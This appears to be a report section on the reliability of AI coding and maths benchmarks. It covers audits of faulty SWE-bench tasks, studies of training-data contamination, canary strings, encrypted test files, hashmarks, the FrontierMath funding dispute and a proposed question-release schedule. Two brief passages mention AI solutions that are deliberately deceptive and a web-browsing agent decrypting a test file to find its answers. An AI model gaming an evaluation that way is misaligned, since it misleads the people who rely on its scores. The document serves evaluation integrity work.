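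In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because of the copying. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the switch raised the agent's index score from 65 to 76 and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July. A filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the total at 249, or 34.1%. In one broken task, the description specifies a single space, but the hidden test requires two.

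The roughly 30% for SWE-bench Pro is a share of the whole public set, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%, not 59.4%. Part of the difference comes from the method, because OpenAI's second audit also looked for lenient tests, while its first covered only tasks that o3 had trouble passing.

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones, even by the lower count. Some of these passes could be due to lenient tests, and others to memory or copying.

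### Coding tests in late 2026

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement. Scale's page for SWE-bench Pro is still online in December 2026, with a top score of 61.5% and no mention of the audits. The leading developers now emphasise other tests. OpenAI's coding results for GPT-6 Astra, as reproduced by Vellum, use Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November, its main coding results were on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

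DeepSWE avoids some of the earlier problems. Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's 113 tasks are original and that its hand-written tests check what a program does, not how the programmer wrote it. DeepSWE still can't reliably rank models with similar scores. OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 72.7% for its older GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis (2026) found the opposite order, with 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol. With 113 tasks, chance could explain either gap.

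*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes a newer benchmark whose graders are also tested. For each of the 100 tasks it describes, the grader must give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. Nearly half the tasks also include extra solutions that the grader must classify correctly, some valid but different and others lazy or deliberately deceptive. Testing the pylint task's grader on a valid solution with a differently named function would have exposed the task's fault before release.

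Pigott chose the final tasks partly because they were difficult for current models. This is risky because OpenAI found in its first audit that more than half of the tasks o3 struggled with were faulty. The tasks without extra solutions therefore deserve particularly close review.

### Should a model developer decide which test to drop?

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has a commercial interest in which coding test people use. It had a possible motive for dropping SWE-bench Verified in February, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9%. But the replacement didn't obviously favour OpenAI. On Scale's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 has 45.9% and GPT-5.2-Codex has 41.0%, and their margins of error overlap. OpenAI also published evidence of contamination in its own model.

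OpenAI had a stronger motive in July. GPT-5.5 had done badly on SWE-bench Pro in the Artificial Analysis index, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol the same week it published the audit. But by then others had found similar faults, and Artificial Analysis had dropped the test. OpenAI's conclusion is probably right, whatever its reasons for publishing it.

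A developer should be free to stop using a test it believes is broken, but others can't easily check its reasons. OpenAI released every rating from its 2024 review, but Ganhotra points out that neither of its 2026 audits came with a verdict for each task. A competitor that doubts that the 82 tasks are faulty can identify only the few that OpenAI used as examples.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a simple rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also publish:

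- how people reviewed the tasks and which ones they removed
- any details that the tests require but the descriptions leave out
- what the benchmark's authors did to prevent leaks and check for them
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

The second score would be especially useful. If OpenAI had named the 82 faulty tasks, anyone with results for each task could have rescored the two hypothetical models on the other 418. Model A, the better model at programming, would have ranked first with 93.3%, ahead of model B with 88.3%.

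Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which are harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or who had reviewed it.

An audit trail wouldn't guarantee a sound test. SWE-bench Verified had much of that trail from the start, since three reviewers rated each task and all their ratings were public, yet it still included at least 82 faulty tasks. The later audit found them partly because reviewers could focus on the tasks that a much stronger model kept failing. Benchmark authors would therefore have to repeat the review as models improve, which takes a lot of work. OpenAI's first audit needed at least 828 individual reviews by engineers, and its second needed 1,430.

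Publishing the details that tests require would also help models pass them. A list that includes the name "get_annotation" gives away part of the answer, and developers may later train models on it. This matters little for public tasks, because the original repairs are already online. The maintainers of a private test could give the full list to an independent auditor and publish only the number of faults and the corrected scores.

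## Should the contents of a test be made public?

Publishing a test lets other people check it for mistakes, but it also lets AI developers train their models on its tasks, which can spoil the test. For example, Scale AI had put tasks from SWE-bench Pro online, so a critic could look for mistakes in 100 of them the day after OpenAI recommended the test. AI developers could train their models on the same tasks. Every compromise that authors have tried leaves part of this problem unsolved.

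### The case for publication

Some faults are found only when outsiders can run the whole test themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found one in the LM Evaluation Harness, free software that researchers use to run benchmarks. When they gave it the reference solutions to MATH, a public set of competition problems, it marked only about 70% correct because it was removing a formatting marker that its answer checker needed. They fixed the bug with the software's developers, and warn that scores on this task from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong. They could make this check because the solutions and the code were both public.

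Readers of a public test can also judge whether the questions resemble their own work. If they doubt a score, they can rerun the test, as long as the model is still available.

### How much contamination raises a score

The main argument against publication is that models may memorise the answers. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, but a fall from 100% to 0% is hard to explain without memorisation.

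Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect directly by training models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Each copy had all 5,000 problems with their solutions and replaced an equal amount of ordinary web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters.

Models that had seen up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to their highest level. But the models had learned the text, not the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, however many copies the model had seen.

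For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. A test is unlikely to make up that much of a commercial model's training data. But larger models in the study benefited more from the same number of copies. Even one copy made almost all the models better at predicting the text of the solutions, although it didn't raise their scores.

A model can easily make a mistake when reciting a long solution from memory. If it has a 99% chance of choosing each of 300 tokens correctly, it has only a 5% chance of reciting the whole solution correctly. This helps explain why scores fell when Schaeffer and colleagues made the models' output more random. For models trained on 1,000 copies of the test, the usual setting for full randomness cut scores by a factor of about 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of contamination.

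The study covers one benchmark, with one model for each combination of size and number of copies, and its largest model is tiny by current standards. Its results therefore don't show how many copies would be harmless in a commercial model. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that deliberate training on test items raised scores by very different amounts on different models and benchmarks, so evaluators can't correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard number of points.

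Developers may also increase the exposure by accident. They usually filter web text for quality before training, and test questions with worked answers look like high-quality text. *Gaperon* (2025) found that one widely used filter ranked benchmark items near the top. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and all the leaked items are among them, those items become 20 times as common in the training data. The filter built for *Gaperon* did not noticeably favour test items.

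### What a private test cannot prevent

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five routes to contamination, and keeping the questions private closes only one of them. Suppose the accountants write their bookkeeping questions from the worked examples in an online tax guide. A model trained on the guide may recall the answers without having seen the questions. The same can happen if a question calls for a forecast of something that has since happened, or follows a pattern so common in the training data that the model doesn't need to work out the answer.

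Private tests stop developers from reading the questions their models fail and adjusting the models to suit them. But there is still no evidence that private tests stay useful for longer, partly because the main study of saturation included only four private tests.

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) points out that a benchmark on bioterrorism, published with its answers, would be a public guide to the subject. This is a good reason to withhold the answers to tests of dangerous capabilities, even if no model ever trains on them. The test's author still needs vetted experts to check the answers.

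### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that an author puts in every public file of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any page that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the idea in 2022, and Reuel and colleagues recommend it in *BetterBench*.

A canary string does nothing unless developers filter for it, and it can't protect copies of the questions posted without it. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce the BIG-bench string. Pages containing the string must have been in their training data. Those pages may not have included any test questions, since people also quote the string when they discuss it.

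Google removes text that contains known benchmark questions instead of filtering by canary string. This catches copies without the string, but only for tests that Google knows about. Filtering by canary string can catch tests that the developer has never heard of, particularly since many authors include the BIG-bench string in their own. Developers could easily use both methods.

An author can use a canary to detect leaks from a private test, but it has to be different from any canary in the public material. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same string in its public repository and in every private item. It treats a model's reproduction of the string as grounds for suspecting a leak if the model's developers never had access to the repository, but that is almost impossible to establish because the repository is public. A string that appeared only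 in the private items would give much clearer evidence.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) proposes a marker that is harder to remove. The researchers reword the questions so that their wording carries a faint statistical pattern, then test whether a model has picked it up. They tried this on billion-parameter models that they had deliberately contaminated. The watermark remains if someone deletes the canary line, but it can only help detect contamination after it has happened.

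### Encrypted files with a published key

Authors can also keep test questions out of training data by encrypting the file and publishing the key next to it. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) suggests something as simple as a password-protected zip file. People can open it in seconds, but programs that collect text from the web generally won't enter the password. Compression without a password is not enough, because some of these programs unpack compressed files automatically.

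Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers sincerely want to avoid contamination. A developer who wants to cheat can decrypt the test file and train on it, and an agent that can browse the web may decrypt it during a test to find the answers. The protection also ends if anyone reposts the questions as plain text. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend a licence that forbids distributing altered copies.

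Encryption doesn't help when an evaluator sends the questions to a model through its developer's own interface. Jacovi and colleagues advise evaluators not to test such a model until its developer offers a way to exclude the questions from training. This puts pressure on the developer, but until it agrees, the public has no score for that model.

### Publishing only part of the test

Some authors publish a test's questions and keep the answers on a server that returns only a score. A developer can still pay people to answer the questions, perhaps without realising that they come from a test. These servers are also expensive to run, and researchers often avoid them. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five randomly chosen datasets with such servers and found, on average, 4.2 models per dataset whose developers cited the dataset without submitting a result.

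Other authors publish a sample of complete items and keep the rest private. Readers can then judge the style and difficulty of the questions, provided the author chose the sample at random. Evaluators can also look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public and private items. Suppose the accountants publish 100 of their 500 bookkeeping questions, and a model gets about 80% on the private ones. Its score on the public questions would have to be about 9 points higher before chance became an unlikely explanation, so this check misses moderate contamination. It also misses contamination that affects both parts equally.

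An author can also keep everything private until the test is retired, then publish it all. Outsiders can then check old scores without putting any current test at risk, but any correction comes too late for a customer who bought the wrong model two years earlier. First Proof shortened the wait to about a week by using each question only once.

### Hashmarks

Bricman's hashmarks publish every question, along with a hash of each answer. A developer can check its own model's answers, but someone who doesn't know the answers can't read them from the file. The procedure has four steps:

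1. Several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes the answers, using the question as the salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts hash their own answers in the same way and leave blank any question they are unsure about.
3. The auditor discards questions that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
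4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the agreed hashes.

To score a model, a developer hashes each of the model's answers together with the question and compares the result with the published hash. The auditor never needs to see a readable answer.

This salt gives weaker protection than the secret salts described earlier. Anyone checking an answer needs to know it, so it can't stop an attacker from guessing. It only forces the attacker to start again for each question, because a table of hashes prepared for one question is useless for another.

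Bricman therefore uses a deliberately slow hash function, set so that each hash takes about a minute on one processor core. Checking one answer to each of 500 questions would take a little over eight hours on one core. But an attacker could crack a yes-or-no question in two minutes. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, trying them all would take about a week on one core, or ten minutes on 1,000 cores. A language model could shorten the search by suggesting the most likely answers first.

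The answers therefore have to be hard to guess. But they also have to match exactly, so the experts need a strict format, and the method can't mark an essay or a computer program that has many correct versions.

Hashmarks also give up much of the benefit of publication. If a developer's answer doesn't match, the developer can't tell whether its model or the answer key is wrong. Agreement among experts reduces mistakes in the key, but it wouldn't catch a mistake they all share. The method works best for short factual answers that would be dangerous to publish.

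### The dispute over FrontierMath

When an author keeps a test secret, everyone else has to trust the people who can see it. Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model's record score in December. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then drew wide attention to the arrangement.

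According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned hold-out set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results. But it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI could study test problems that its competitors could not see.

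Epoch also acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was paying, yet many did not know. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organization should have pushed harder for openness from the start, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch promised to disclose funding and data access publicly, and to tell future contributors about both before they took part.

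Epoch's first reply to the post mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such an agreement. OpenAI could also have used the problems without training on them, for example to choose between versions of a model. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used them to guide the development of o3, and nobody has shown otherwise.

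The hold-out set was meant to provide an independent check. In its first reply, Epoch said OpenAI had not seen it, but in the later statement Epoch explained that it was still finalising the set. The set would contain 50 problems, which OpenAI would receive without the solutions. Epoch therefore could not have used the finished set to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

A set of 50 problems can also reveal only large differences in score. If a model scored 25% on the other 250 problems, it would have to score about 12% or lower on the hold-out set before chance became an unlikely explanation for the gap. OpenAI could in principle pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems as well, though that would be slow and expensive.

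Secrecy probably also delayed the discovery of errors in FrontierMath. Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems in 2026, about eighteen months after it introduced the benchmark. But the problems are very difficult, and publishing them would not have guaranteed an early correction. SWE-bench Verified was public for just as long before OpenAI audited it and found 82 faulty tasks.

These risks are only partly reduced by secure enclaves. They now affect the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, because tests with private items or answers make up 60% of it.

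### New York's law on admissions tests

Makers of university admissions tests faced a similar choice decades ago. In 1979, after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups, New York passed a law that forced them to release their questions after use. The law, published by the New York State Senate as *Disclosure of test contents*, requires a test maker to file the scored questions, the answers and the scoring rules with the state within 30 days of releasing the results. Students can then get copies of the questions and their own marked answers.

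Students in New York and Florida soon found errors in disclosed tests, and their discoveries led to higher scores for about 269,000 people nationwide (Heard, 1981, *California Adopts Disclosure Law for Standardized Test*). In March 1981, the College Board, which sponsors the SAT admissions test, adopted disclosure as a national policy.

The law also increased the demand for new questions. Heard reports that the SAT's developer began making up to 10 new tests a year instead of six or seven, and passed some of the cost on to students in New York. By 1990, replacing a disclosed SAT cost more than $300,000, according to a College Board official quoted in Walsh's *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (1990). At that price, three extra tests a year would cost over $900,000.

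Test makers also limited how many tests they had to disclose by offering the SAT less often in New York. By 1990, students could take it four times a year there and six times elsewhere. The College Board blamed the cost of disclosure, while a campaigner for the law accused the test makers of punishing the state. It is hard to tell how much each explanation accounts for, because the College Board had both a real expense and a reason to make the law unpopular.

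In *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (McCurn, 1995), the test makers argued that they couldn't safely reuse a question after publishing it. The state's expert thought reuse was plausible, because students would eventually find it easier to learn the subject than to memorise a growing stock of old questions. But he wanted more research before recommending it. The judge concluded that disclosed questions had lost most or all of their value to the test makers. He ruled that, temporarily, the College Board had to disclose only four SATs a year.

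The state's argument for reuse is much weaker for AI. A student can't easily memorise thousands of solutions, but the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained could memorise much of a test with 5,000 problems. Benchmark authors should therefore assume that a published question needs a replacement.

New York's later compromises are more useful to benchmark makers. If the College Board offers seven or more SAT sittings a year in the state, the current law requires it to disclose only four of the tests. The law requires disclosure of only one medical admissions test every four years. Students learn in advance which sittings the test maker will disclose. The law covers only questions that count towards a score, so test makers can keep unscored questions private and use them to link one test to another. Test makers must also keep a file of complaints about the questions and their replies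 to them, and anyone can ask to see it.

### A release schedule

The accountants could use a similar system for the bookkeeping test. They might write 550 questions, use a public random number to choose 50 as examples, and keep the other 500 for scoring.

| When | What the accountants release | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | The 50 examples with answers, the scoring code, a hash of the full test, and a list of funders and everyone with access | The public |
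| Before the first run | All 500 questions and answers | Two independent reviewers, in confidence |
| With each score | The model's result on each question, identified only by a code number | The public |
| Within 30 days of answering a complaint | The complaint and the reply, without the text of private questions | The public |
| Every year | The 100 questions that have been in use longest, with their answers | The public |
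| Within 30 days of retirement | All remaining questions and answers | The public |

They would need 100 new questions a year to keep the test at 500. The 400 questions that stay in use would link each year's version to the next. With a hash tree, outsiders could check each question as the accountants released it.

Some events should bring the release forward:

| Event | Early release |
|---|---|
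| Private questions appear online, or a model reproduces their canary string | The affected questions and answers, once the accountants have removed them from the test |
| The reviewers find faults in more than 5% of the questions | The faulty questions and corrected scores, within 30 days |
| One developer gains access to private questions | The same questions to everyone, within 30 days |
| The accountants stop maintaining the test | Everything, from a copy held by an independent organisation |

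The numbers are only suggestions, and authors who can easily write new questions should release them faster. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the author would give the questions to vetted reviewers and the regulator instead of the public, but would still publish the number of faults and the corrected scores.

The accountants should publish both tables before the first run, so that they can't quietly delay releasing embarrassing questions after seeing the scores.
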